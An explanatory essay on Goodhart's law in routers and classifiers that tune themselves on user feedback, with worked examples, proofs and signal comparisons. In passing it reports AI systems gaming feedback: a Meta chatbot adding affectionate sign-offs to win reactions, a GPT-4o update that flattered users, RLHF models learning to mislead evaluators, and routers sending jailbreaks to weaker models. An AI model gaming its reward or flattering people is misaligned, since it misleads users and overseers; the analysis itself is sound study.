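# Goodhart's law in systems that tune their own routing and classification on user feedback

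## What a self-tuning router is and what Goodhart's law says

A self-tuning router is software that decides which of several models, skills or procedures should handle a user's request, and adjusts how it decides according to how users react. Voice assistants need such routers to choose between services, such as music and shopping. Chat assistants may need them to choose between a cheap, fast language model and an expensive one, as the router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 does. The router adjusts itself to raise a score. Operators cannot directly observe whether people got what they needed, so they compute the score from things they can count, such as thumbs-up clicks, repeated questions and return visits. The usual objection to this arrangement is Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. According to Goodhart's law,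 a statistical relationship that held while nobody used it to guide decisions may break down once somebody does.

### One request through the loop

Suppose someone tells Amazon's Alexa to "play Frozen". *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages such a request passes through. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. A language-understanding component then ranks the possible readings, since the user may want the film or the soundtrack. This component is a *classifier*, meaning it assigns a request to a category. The *router* then picks what will handle the request. Alexa's router chooses among pairs of one reading and one skill (a service that can carry out the request), so a single choice settles both what the request means and which skill handles it.

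The router's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an option. The policy gives each option a probability, perhaps 0.9 for the film and 0.1 for the soundtrack, and the router picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it plays the film, the user might say "no, the songs", watch to the end, or leave the room. Such reactions are *usage feedback*. Feedback is explicit when the user gives a rating and implicit when the operator has to infer an opinion from behaviour. The system turns the feedback into a *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase. Alexa's reward combines explicit feedback, implicit feedback and the output of machine-learning models.

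The log now has a new row with the request, the option taken, its probability and the reward. Engineers train a new policy on a batch of such rows to favour the options that earned more reward, then check and deploy it. The new policy's choices fill the next batch. In a live experiment on about six million customers, Kachuee and colleagues trained four policies in a row, one a week. They trained the first on the old system's logs and each later one on two weeks of traffic from the experiment itself. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router for language models whose operator can freeze it after the initial training, which stops further optimization for the reward, or let it keep updating from live feedback.

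Researchers treat this as a *contextual bandit*, a learning problem that *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) credits to Langford and Zhang's work of 2007. In round $t$ the system sees a request $x_t$, picks one option $a_t$ out of $K$, and observes the reward $r(x_t, a_t)$ of that option only. In *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026), the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward. Over a given run of $T$ requests, that total is

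$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a=1}^{K} \pi(a \mid x_t)\, r(x_t, a),$$

where $\pi(a \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives option $a$ for request $x_t$. Each option's reward counts in proportion to how often the router would pick it. The words "of that option only" cause much of the trouble in practice. Once the film has started, nobody learns how the soundtrack would have gone down, and a log of a million requests has at least a million such holes in it.

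Only the term $r$ in the formula represents the user's interests. The *goal* is what the operator wants the system to achieve for its users, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, the goal is that the person gets the *Frozen* she had in mind. The *proxy* is the measured quantity that the system optimises instead. The notation can obscure this distinction. In *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026), for instance, the router observes a yes-or-no variable that is defined to equal 1 when the response satisfies the user's requirements. In a real product, the operator sees only whether the user clicked and has to assume whether the response satisfied them. The reward may also include things the user never asked for. In *OrcaRouter*, it reflects generation cost and operational penalties as well as response quality, so it can rise because the answers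 got cheaper.

### Tuning the router and training the model that answers

Tuning a router changes which model or skill gets a request, while training the answering model changes the answers themselves. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an answering model at Meta, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They built a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot messages would receive a "Love" reaction, and trained a Llama model partly on that prediction. In a live test, the version that gave the most weight to Love reactions drew 28 percent more of them than the baseline. Han and colleagues also report that training too hard on this reward can produce a model that adds closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

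A router cannot write such a line. It only picks from a fixed list of models, so it has far fewer unintended ways to collect reward. But if one of those models signs off warmly and users respond with hearts, a router tuned on hearts will send that model more traffic, and the score will rise for the same bad reason.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes the structure these cases share. It defines the proxy gap as $\Delta = r^{\star} - \tilde{r}$, where $r^{\star}$ is the true, unobserved objective and $\tilde{r}$ is the proxy reward. It calls a reward misspecified when $\tilde{r}$ does not rank outputs in the same order as $r^{\star}$.

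For a router, a proxy that ranks the options in the right order matters more than one that scores them accurately. If 100 people ask for "Frozen", suppose the film would satisfy 60 of them and the soundtrack 80. A proxy that scores the film 20 and the soundtrack 30 is far off on both, but the router still correctly picks the soundtrack. If the proxy scores the film 75 and the soundtrack 70, it is within 15 points of the truth on both, but the router wrongly picks the film every time.

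The evidence that Wang and colleagues survey comes from model training. It is relevant to routers because in both cases an optimiser raises a number that is only a proxy for the goal. But the effects of Meta's retraining of a 70-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to how much damage a choice among five skills can do, so anyone who applies a figure from model training to a router should say where it came from.

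### Why operators use feedback at all

Given these problems, an operator might prefer to train on experts' grades of the routing decisions. Kachuee and colleagues reject this for Alexa because annotation is very expensive and too slow for a system to which developers frequently add new skills. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) assumes that expert supervision will cost more as model outputs become more complex. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments did not test it because they used a language model in place of the expert.

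Han and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that annotators are not the users. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, while users bring their own purposes and values to a chatbot. Han and colleagues do not claim to optimise users' real satisfaction, and they describe hearts and similar signals as practical proxies. Replacing annotators with users therefore exchanges one proxy for another. The new proxy comes from the right people but gives much less information about each answer.

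There is now decent evidence that users know things nobody else in the loop knows. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took good answers to 500 hard prompts and had a model damage each in four ways, for example by dropping the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models, the one that had done the damage and a smaller one, then tried to repair the answers with and without a simulated user's complaint. The larger model succeeded in 95.6 percent of cases with the complaint and 86.3 percent without it, and the smaller one in 77.9 percent with it and 42.7 percent without.

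On 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the gains were similar in size (89 against 70 percent, and 53 against 26), but these results are less reliable. The grader checked whether a revision had addressed the complaint, which favours the revision written by someone who had read the complaint. In a manual check of this grading, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the constructed cases.

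Having another model do the grading does not obviously solve the problem either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, and asked a strong model to compare the two revisions. The judge preferred the fixed answer 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller.

All this makes a stronger case for written complaints than for clicks, because a complaint describes the fault and a thumbs-down does not. Even so, the filter Don-Yehiya and colleagues used kept only 47.9 percent of complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Many of the others were probably personal, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan. Researchers still disagree about whether such feedback is too noisy to train on, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote partly to answer earlier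 work that had concluded it was.

### Goodhart's remark and Strathern's sentence

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls what followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". The authorities wanted to rely on interest rates instead of direct controls on bank lending. They based part of their case on the demand for money, a statistical relationship linking the amount of money people hold to their incomes and to interest rates. Goodhart had helped to estimate this relationship at the Bank of England. The Bank preferred to judge monetary conditions by a broad measure, £M3, which counts interest-bearing deposits as well as ordinary ones.

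Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributes a large part of this growth to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits, though critics blamed lax policy. Banks bid deposit rates up so far that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again, which added to £M3. The same relationship for M1, a narrow measure of money, stayed stable. The pattern recurred in most developed countries, and the measure that broke down most clearly was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

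Goodhart stated his law as a joke in a footnote for a conference in Sydney in 1975. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account posted online, gives that wording and describes the line as a throwaway based on "limited empirical observation". The 1997 memoir omits "tend to" and says the regularity "will collapse". Both versions are about a government that tries to use a relationship between economic quantities to guide policy, and people who change their behaviour as a result. The economist Robert Lucas made the point about behaviour rigorously at about the same time.

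Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. Strathern was tidying an earlier version from *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996), "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her wording applies to exam results and click rates as well as the money supply. It leaves out Goodhart's "tend to" and does not mention how much pressure is put on the measure. Strictly, it is a claim about the measure and not about the service, so a hospital could improve under a target even as the target figure became useless for comparing hospitals.

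Neither version shows that every proxy fails or indicates how soon one will. Wang and colleagues report that in model training, a high proxy reward typically goes with real quality at first, but the two diverge when strong optimisation pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the data behind the reward. The timing depends on the proxy and on how strongly it is optimised. A router's situation also differs somewhat from the Bank's. The banks themselves adapted in 1972, whereas most of the adapting in a router is done by the training procedure, which searches for whatever choices raise the reward. Companies that supply skills and profit from traffic could still come to behave rather like the banks. Goodhart's law covers at least four ways for a proxy to fail, and they call for different remedies.

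### Drift, error and changes in the traffic

*Proxy drift* is a growing gap between the proxy score and how well the system meets the goal. An operator has to distinguish it from ordinary error, which exists before any tuning starts. People hit the wrong button, and a question that looks like a rephrasing may be a new question. Such random mistakes average out over millions of requests. A steady bias, such as contented users leaving more ratings than annoyed ones, does not average out, but it shifts the score by roughly the same amount every week.

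The traffic can also change, for example when a film comes out, a new skill launches, or a different group of customers buys the device. Both the score and the service then change even though nobody has touched the router. Kachuee and colleagues cite the need to keep up with such changes as a reason to update the policy often.

An operator can separate the three by keeping some randomly chosen users on an old, frozen router and grading a sample of requests from both groups against the goal, with a measure not used in training. For example, after ten weeks the frozen router might score 80 on the proxy and 75 on the graded sample, while the tuned router scores 86 and 74, all on the same scale. The gap between proxy and graded scores is then 5 points for the frozen router and 12 for the tuned one. A change in traffic would affect both groups and a steady error would appear in both gaps, so the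 extra 7 points probably come from the tuning. If that excess keeps growing with each update, the proxy is drifting.

Someone tracking only the proxy would see the same ten weeks as a gain of 6 points, which makes drift harder to catch than an ordinary bad update. Kachuee and colleagues could see that the fourth policy in the Alexa experiment earned slightly less reward than the third, because they were measuring reward. The Bank of England had a partial safeguard in M1, which kept behaving normally while £M3 did not. But M1 was also a proxy, so the Bank could not use it to tell whether the policy was working.

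Before choosing a signal, the operator of such a loop has to understand how the score can diverge from the quality of the service, and has to state the goal against which signals will be judged. The operator then sets rules for turning logs into labels, since bad labels train a bad policy even when the signal is good. After that, the operator decides how strongly to optimise the signal and how far a single update may change the routing. The outside measures and the frozen group must be running before the first update ships, because nobody can recreate that baseline later. The operator uses both to decide when to roll back the live system.

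## How the score can rise while the service gets worse

Suppose an assistant's router divides 100,000 requests a week between a fast language model and a slow one. Of these requests, 80 percent are simple and 20 percent are hard. The fast model correctly answers 95 percent of the simple requests and 55 percent of the hard ones, while the slow model correctly answers 96 percent and 85 percent. Users notice 80 percent of the errors on simple requests but only 20 percent of those on hard ones, since people who ask hard questions often cannot check the answers. These numbers are invented but plausible, and they are enough for the score to rise while the answers get worse.

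### Moving the hard requests to the fast model

The goal in this example is correct answers, and the proxy is a satisfaction score. A request scores 100 points if the user notices no error and 0 if she does. Waiting for the slow model lowers the score by 10 points.

At first the router sends simple requests to the fast model and hard ones to the slow model. The fast model gets 5 percent of the simple requests wrong and users notice four-fifths of those errors, so simple requests average 96 points. The slow model gets 15 percent of the hard requests wrong and users notice a fifth of those errors. The wait takes off 10 more points, so hard requests average 87. Measured satisfaction is therefore 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 87 = 94.2 percent, and 93 percent of all answers are correct.

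Then the router tries the fast model on some hard requests. The fast model gets 45 percent of them wrong, but users notice errors in only 9 percent, and nobody has to wait. It therefore scores 91 points to the slow model's 87, so training moves all the hard requests to the fast model. Measured satisfaction rises to 95.0 percent, while correctness falls to 87 percent and weekly errors increase from 7,000 to 13,000.

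Users notice 1,200 of the 6,000 extra errors, which lowers the score by 120,000 points. Sparing 20,000 people the wait adds 200,000. An operator who logged errors and waits separately would at least see noticed errors rise from 3,800 to 5,000. But according to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), most routing methods use one blended score, typically an error rate combined with a cost penalty. Such a score cannot distinguish an expensive but safe choice from a cheap and wrong one.

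The change makes the service worse even after allowing for users' dislike of waiting. If the score keeps the 10-point deduction for the wait but counts every error, noticed or not, the slow model scores 75 on hard requests and the fast model 55, and the change lowers the overall score from 91 to 87. The router went wrong because its score included the full deduction for the wait but only a fifth of the errors on hard requests.

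Requiring a minimum level of satisfaction would not have helped. The router in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* keeps costs down while meeting a required level of satisfaction, which the paper also calls a quality constraint. If that level were 94.5 percent here, the worse policy would pass and the better one would fail.

### How many errors users have to notice

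The conflict depends on $n$, the share of errors on hard requests that users notice. The slow model makes 30 fewer errors per 100 hard requests, so it gains $30n$ points for accuracy and loses 10 for the wait. It scores higher when $30n > 10$, or when users notice more than a third of the errors.

| Share of hard errors noticed | Slow model's score on hard requests | Fast model's score on hard requests | Change in overall satisfaction after the move |
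|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 100 | +2.0 |
| 20% | 87 | 91 | +0.8 |
| 33.3% | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| 50% | 82.5 | 77.5 | −1.0 |
| 100% | 75 | 55 | −4.0 |

Correctness falls by 6 points in every row, but when users notice more than one-third of errors, the score falls too, and a router that follows the score does not move the hard requests. A smaller penalty for waiting would also remove the conflict. With 20 percent of errors noticed, the slow model scores higher if the wait lowers its score by less than 6 points. Operators choose how to include waiting in the score, and their methods differ. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes a rule that divides estimated quality by a term that grows with the delay.

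It is less clear how much users notice in practice. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports interviews in which most participants thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew, though some were less sure. This fits the assumption that hard errors are harder to spot, but the participants were judging their own abilities.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared satisfaction ratings with task results. Three people rated 150 transcripts in which AI agents handled retail and airline requests from simulated customers. The agents had failed the customer's task in 57.5 percent of the conversations rated satisfactory and in 57.3 percent of the whole sample, so a good rating carried essentially no information about success. In a separate set of maths tutoring sessions, 38.7 percent of the sessions that people rated at least 8 out of 10 had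 ended in a wrong answer.

This is worse than the invented example assumes, but it probably overstates the problem for many products. The raters were reading a stranger's conversation, whereas a real customer finds out when the refund fails to arrive. Bodhwani and colleagues may have found a more useful result when they gave a language model the same kind of transcript together with the agent's actions and the customer's goal. Because the model had this evidence about the outcome, only 20.0 percent of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2 percent of all those it judged.

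Reading users' reactions more accurately cannot supply that evidence. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts a user's next message into four types, such as "satisfied" and "wrong answer", with a reported accuracy of 98.8 percent. If a user thanks the assistant for a wrong answer, even a perfect classifier will mark her as satisfied. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in model training, where a flawed proxy may give the same reward to a valid proof and a fabricated one.

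An operator can directly estimate how often people accept wrong answers by showing them answers already known to be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) calls this the human false positive rate and compares it before and after training on human feedback. It uses only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so that a different mix of questions doesn't distort the comparison.

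### Four kinds of failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can break the statistical link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from picking winners on a noisy score. Write the proxy as $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is how far an option's true quality lies above the average and $\varepsilon$ is an independent error. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

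$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m .$$

With equal variances this is $m/2$, because quality and error then have the same distribution and on average each contributes half of any given score. Selection therefore improves the goal half as much as the proxy. If an operator tries 40 routing rules on a small segment (a slice of traffic measured separately) and the best one scores 6 points above average, she should expect its quality to be about 3 points above average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to errors that depend on the goal. For high scores, the goal's share becomes $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$, where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ that of the error and $c$ their covariance.

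The option with the highest score is still the most likely to be the best if all the scores are equally noisy. If they aren't, a skill with 12 ratings can outscore one with 12,000 by luck. Testing the winner again on fresh data gives an unbiased estimate of the gain.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a noisy proxy depends on how often extreme errors occur, and that optimisation can be counterproductive when they are common enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality, so that the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises. Minutes of listening can contain very large errors, because people fall asleep with the music on, whereas a thumbs-up worth one point can add only a small error per request. Capping the reward per request would limit the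 damage.

*Extremal* failure happens when selection pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the first week of the example, the fast model handled only simple requests. Its satisfaction score was 96 and its correctness 95, so a check would have found the score trustworthy. On hard requests, the same model scored 91 but was right 55 percent of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. More data from the first week would not have revealed the problem; somebody would have had to grade the fast model on hard requests before the policy moved them to it.

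In *causal* failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated in ordinary data, but the operator's action raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Suppose a voice assistant treats a repeated question as a sign of failure, which it often is. One skill closes the microphone right after answering, so fewer people repeat themselves. The router then sends that skill more traffic, and repeated questions decline even though the answers are no better.

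*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length just produces longer answers. References may work similarly. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to judge dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. A router trained on such reactions would favour whichever model cites the most. To check whether a signal has this problem, an operator can assign requests at random to two models, grade the answers, and see whether the model that scores higher on the signal also gives better answers.

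*Adversarial* failure involves someone else with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A company that earns money from each request its skill handles might ask for a rating only after a success, and so win traffic from a better competitor. The obvious defence is to use signals that suppliers cannot influence. Users can also be adversaries. The survey of routing methods cites a benchmark in which some category-based routers sent jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) to weaker, less safe models. An attacker who learned which wording led to those models could use it deliberately.

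*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post on an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second complaint is fair, since Goodhart was describing a relationship that broke down, whereas ordinary noise leaves the relationship intact and exaggerates the gain. This difference is a reason for operators to keep the category, because an exaggerated gain calls for a discount, while a score that no longer tracks the goal may call for undoing the update.

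### When the score leaves something out

In the fast-and-slow example, the score left out most of the errors on hard requests, and the router became faster but less accurate on those requests. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case, in which a proxy omits something people value.

In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. An optimiser receives a proxy that is also continuous and strictly increasing but depends on only $J < L$ attributes. Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimiser could raise the proxy by shifting resources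 from that attribute to one that the proxy includes.

Settling at such a point need not be a disaster, because the lowest value may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is intolerable. For any level of utility $u$, however low, complete optimisation of the proxy leaves utility no higher than $u$ if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every such proxy exactly when, for each $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad.

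Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender that has four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. When the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If none could drop below zero, the loss would be serious but bounded. Full optimisation would leave revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1, compared with 20 if all four attributes stood at 5.

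A router's losses are bounded as well. It chooses from a fixed list, so it can do no worse than picking the worst option for every request. In the example, the fast model is less accurate on both simple and hard requests, so sending it everything produces 13,000 expected errors a week, the most that any policy choosing between these two models can produce. The router has already reached that maximum, so expected errors could rise only if one of the models got worse or the traffic changed.

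Other assumptions fit real systems imperfectly. Operators stop or revise the optimisation long before it reaches its limit. Users notice some hard errors, so the score partly reflects them, and if users notice more than one-third, the result reverses. There may also be no trade-off between accuracy and speed to exploit. In the multi-step tasks of *RouterWorld* (2026), a test environment for routers, the largest model was both the most accurate and the quickest overall, so a router optimised only for speed would still have selected it.

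The reasoning behind the first theorem largely applies to a router with a fixed list, although the theorem's unlimited loss does not. Training will tend to sacrifice something unmeasured when doing so improves something measured. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more hopeful result for operators who keep revising the proxy. Utility is guaranteed to improve if the proxy always covers the attributes where an extra unit of resources currently does the most good, and if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves only a short way between revisions.

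### When users stop asking

So far, the same 100,000 requests have arrived every week. But people who keep getting bad answers to hard questions may stop asking them. If the number of simple requests stays the same, the figures change as follows.

| Situation | Measured satisfaction | Share of answers correct | Correct answers per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard requests go to the slow model | 94.2% | 93.0% | 93,000 |
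| Hard requests go to the fast model | 95.0% | 87.0% | 87,000 |
| Half the hard requests have disappeared | 95.4% | 90.6% | 81,500 |
| All the hard requests have disappeared | 96.0% | 95.0% | 76,000 |

In the last row, both percentages are higher than before the router's first change, but the assistant gives 17,000 fewer correct answers a week. Even an operator who grades a random sample of current traffic would see correctness dip and then recover. A control group on a frozen router would reveal the loss, because its users would keep asking hard questions. The comparison has to use correct answers per user originally assigned to each group, because a percentage of current requests leaves out the questions users have stopped asking.

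*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. The change may be in who uses the service or in what a given user wants. It can be welcome, as when people learn that an assistant has become good at something and ask for it more often. But a system can also improve its score by losing the users who are hardest to serve.

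Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with several types of user. Whenever the recommender showed someone an article, their user type became more interested in the topic, and its loyalty to the service rose or fell depending on how much the article appealed to it. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. They stress that they built this shift into the simulation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often it happens on real platforms.

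One experiment tested whether the training method makes the shift in the user population larger. Half the runs added an outer loop, which trained 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. The outer loop made predictions more accurate and made the user population change faster. Among recommenders more than 60 percent accurate, those trained with the outer loop also changed the population more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

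Many router teams have an outer loop of this kind without calling it one. If a team runs several versions of the router for a month and keeps the one with the highest average satisfaction, a version that has lost its most demanding users has an advantage. This is true even if each version is a contextual bandit, which learns from the reward on the current request and so should gain nothing from driving a user away next week. Removing the outer loop does not guarantee that the problem goes away. In a simpler test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner designed to optimize only its immediate reward still kept choosing the action that led to more reward later in three of five runs. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. That worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

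Even if every user stays, the loop also changes its logs, because once all the hard requests go to the fast model, the log gains no new examples of the slow model answering them. If users later became better at spotting errors and noticed half of them, the fast model's score on hard requests would drop from 91 to 77.5, but the router would have no current score for the slow model to compare it with. In *RouterWorld*, several routers that had only the results of their own choices ended up sending everything to a single model. That model happened to be the best one, but in the fast-and-slow example it would be the worse one, and the router could detect this only by still sending a small random share of hard requests to the slow model.

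## Choosing the goal and the feedback signal

In the fast-and-slow example, the operator made her mistake before any training, when she adopted a satisfaction score that missed most errors on hard requests. To avoid this, an operator can first write down what the service should achieve, then list the signals she could collect and work out which failures each would miss. Bing, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter have all had to choose such signals, and their experience gives some idea of how the common ones behave. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 is the best-known case involving an actual router, but it is by far the hardest to interpret.

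### Writing a goal that two graders can agree on

"Give helpful answers" is a poor goal because two graders can disagree about an answer without either being wrong. The operator of the fast-and-slow assistant could write this instead:

- The answer contains no error that would change what the user does next.
- The answer respects every condition in the request, such as a budget or a deadline.
- A simple request gets an answer within 5 seconds and a hard one within a minute.
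- A user who describes an emergency gets the emergency procedure first, whatever else she asked.

None of these statements mentions clicks. It helps to write them before looking at the logs, because otherwise people tend to limit the goal to what the logs already contain.

To test the wording, two people grade the same 50 requests without consulting each other. Their raw agreement can mislead when most answers are good. If each grader passes 90 percent of the answers and they agree on 46 of the 50, that looks like excellent agreement. But two people who each passed 90 percent of answers at random would still agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

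$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

The graders reached a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The operator should read the four disputed answers and rewrite whichever statement caused the disagreement.

The statements will also conflict, so she has to decide how much of one to give up for another. In the earlier example's score, for instance, ten waits were as bad as one wrong answer.

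### Four questions about each signal

For each candidate signal, the operator asks who gives it and how often, what besides good service raises it, and which failures don't change it.

Who gives feedback matters because the people who respond are rarely typical. For example, suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 90 percent are good. If 1 percent of satisfied users and 3 percent of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the model gets 900 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down, or 75 percent positive. A second model gives the same number of equally good answers but has a warmer manner, so 2 percent of its satisfied users rate it. It gets 1,800 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down, or 86 percent positive. A router that compared the two percentages would send traffic to the second model for no gain in quality.

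How often users give feedback determines how small a difference the operator can detect. With 1,200 ratings and a true rate of 75 percent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 1200}$, or about 1.3 points. A segment with 1 percent of the traffic would have 12 ratings and a standard error of 12.5 points, so a router tuned separately on that segment would mostly be fitting noise.

The third question is about unwanted ways to raise the score. Flattery raises ratings, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in spring 2025. Meta found that affectionate sign-offs raise Love reactions. Operators skip the fourth question most often, perhaps because it concerns events that the log doesn't record.

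| Signal | Who gives it, and how often | What else moves it | Failures that leave it unmoved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A small minority, often people with strong feelings | Flattery; agreement; the moment at which the product asks | Wrong answers that sound right |
| Reactions, such as hearts | Few users, mostly in casual conversation | Warmth, jokes, emotional topics, anger | Friendly answers that are no use |
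| Rephrasing | Anyone who still wants an answer; common with voice assistants | Misheard speech; a user who is exploring variations | Users who give up, or who believe a wrong answer |
| Model switching | People who know that other models exist | Usage limits, curiosity, a new launch, impatience | Errors nobody notices; bad service to people who never open the menu |
| Abandonment | Everyone, since every session ends | A finished task; an interruption; a long wait | Wrong answers that end the session normally |
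| Return visits | Everyone, but only after days or weeks | Habit, reminders, price, lack of an alternative, an unsolved problem | Rare serious errors among many good answers |
| Completed tasks | The operator's own records, where a task has a recorded end | Easier tasks; a looser definition of "complete" | Side effects; the wrong task done successfully |

The first five signals all depend on the user knowing that something went wrong, so they don't change when a wrong answer goes unnoticed. Combining them therefore does little for the fast-and-slow operator. Completed tasks can reveal such an error if the outcome reaches the operator's records, for example when a customer returns the wrong part. If no signal reveals the error, someone has to grade the answers to find it.

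The operator can also measure how much a signal misses before adopting it. She takes 100 old answers to hard requests that graders have marked wrong and counts how many drew a complaint, a rephrasing or a switch. If 20 did, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the true share is very probably below the one-third needed for the score in the earlier example to stop rewarding the fast model. A few graders could do this check in an afternoon, and it would have exposed the problem before the first update.

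Waiting longer before counting a success often improves the feedback signal. In August 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that plugin rankings would favour plugins (add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services) that people keep using after installation. An installation shows only that the description appealed to someone. Continued use is better evidence that the plugin works, though people also keep using mediocre tools when their employer has chosen them.

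### Bing's bug and YouTube's watch time

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug showed users very poor search results. Everyone could agree that the service had got worse, but distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Bing's management had been tracking both numbers as signs of success. Queries rose because people who could not find what they wanted searched again, and revenue rose because the advertisements looked relatively attractive beside such bad results.

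Kohavi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by splitting the first number in two:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{user}} = \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}$$

Good search results should lower the number of queries per session, because people finish sooner, and raise the number of sessions per user, because people come back. Total queries are the product of the two, so they can rise even when both measures get worse. Someone who normally runs 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each makes 20 queries. If bad results push her to 2.3 queries a session and put her off one session in ten, she makes 20.7. An assistant's operator can split requests per user in a similar way, by counting new tasks separately from repeated attempts at an old one.

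Kohavi and colleagues therefore preferred sessions per user as the main measure of success. However, this metric seldom moves much within an experiment, and they found that running an experiment for longer hardly narrowed the confidence interval. A router that retrains every week could not learn much from it. It is more useful for checking whether the weekly signal still tracks success.

YouTube first recommended videos that people were likely to click, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, then the company's vice-president of engineering, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20 percent. YouTube kept the change because it believed that watch time better reflected value to viewers. An operator who replaces a bad proxy should expect a similar drop in the old measure and decide in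 advance not to count it against the new one. Otherwise the first report will make the change look like a failure, and someone will reverse it.

Watch time was also an imperfect goal, because people can spend an evening watching videos and regret it. YouTube added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few viewers answer, so the company trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given, and holds back some real answers to check the predictions.

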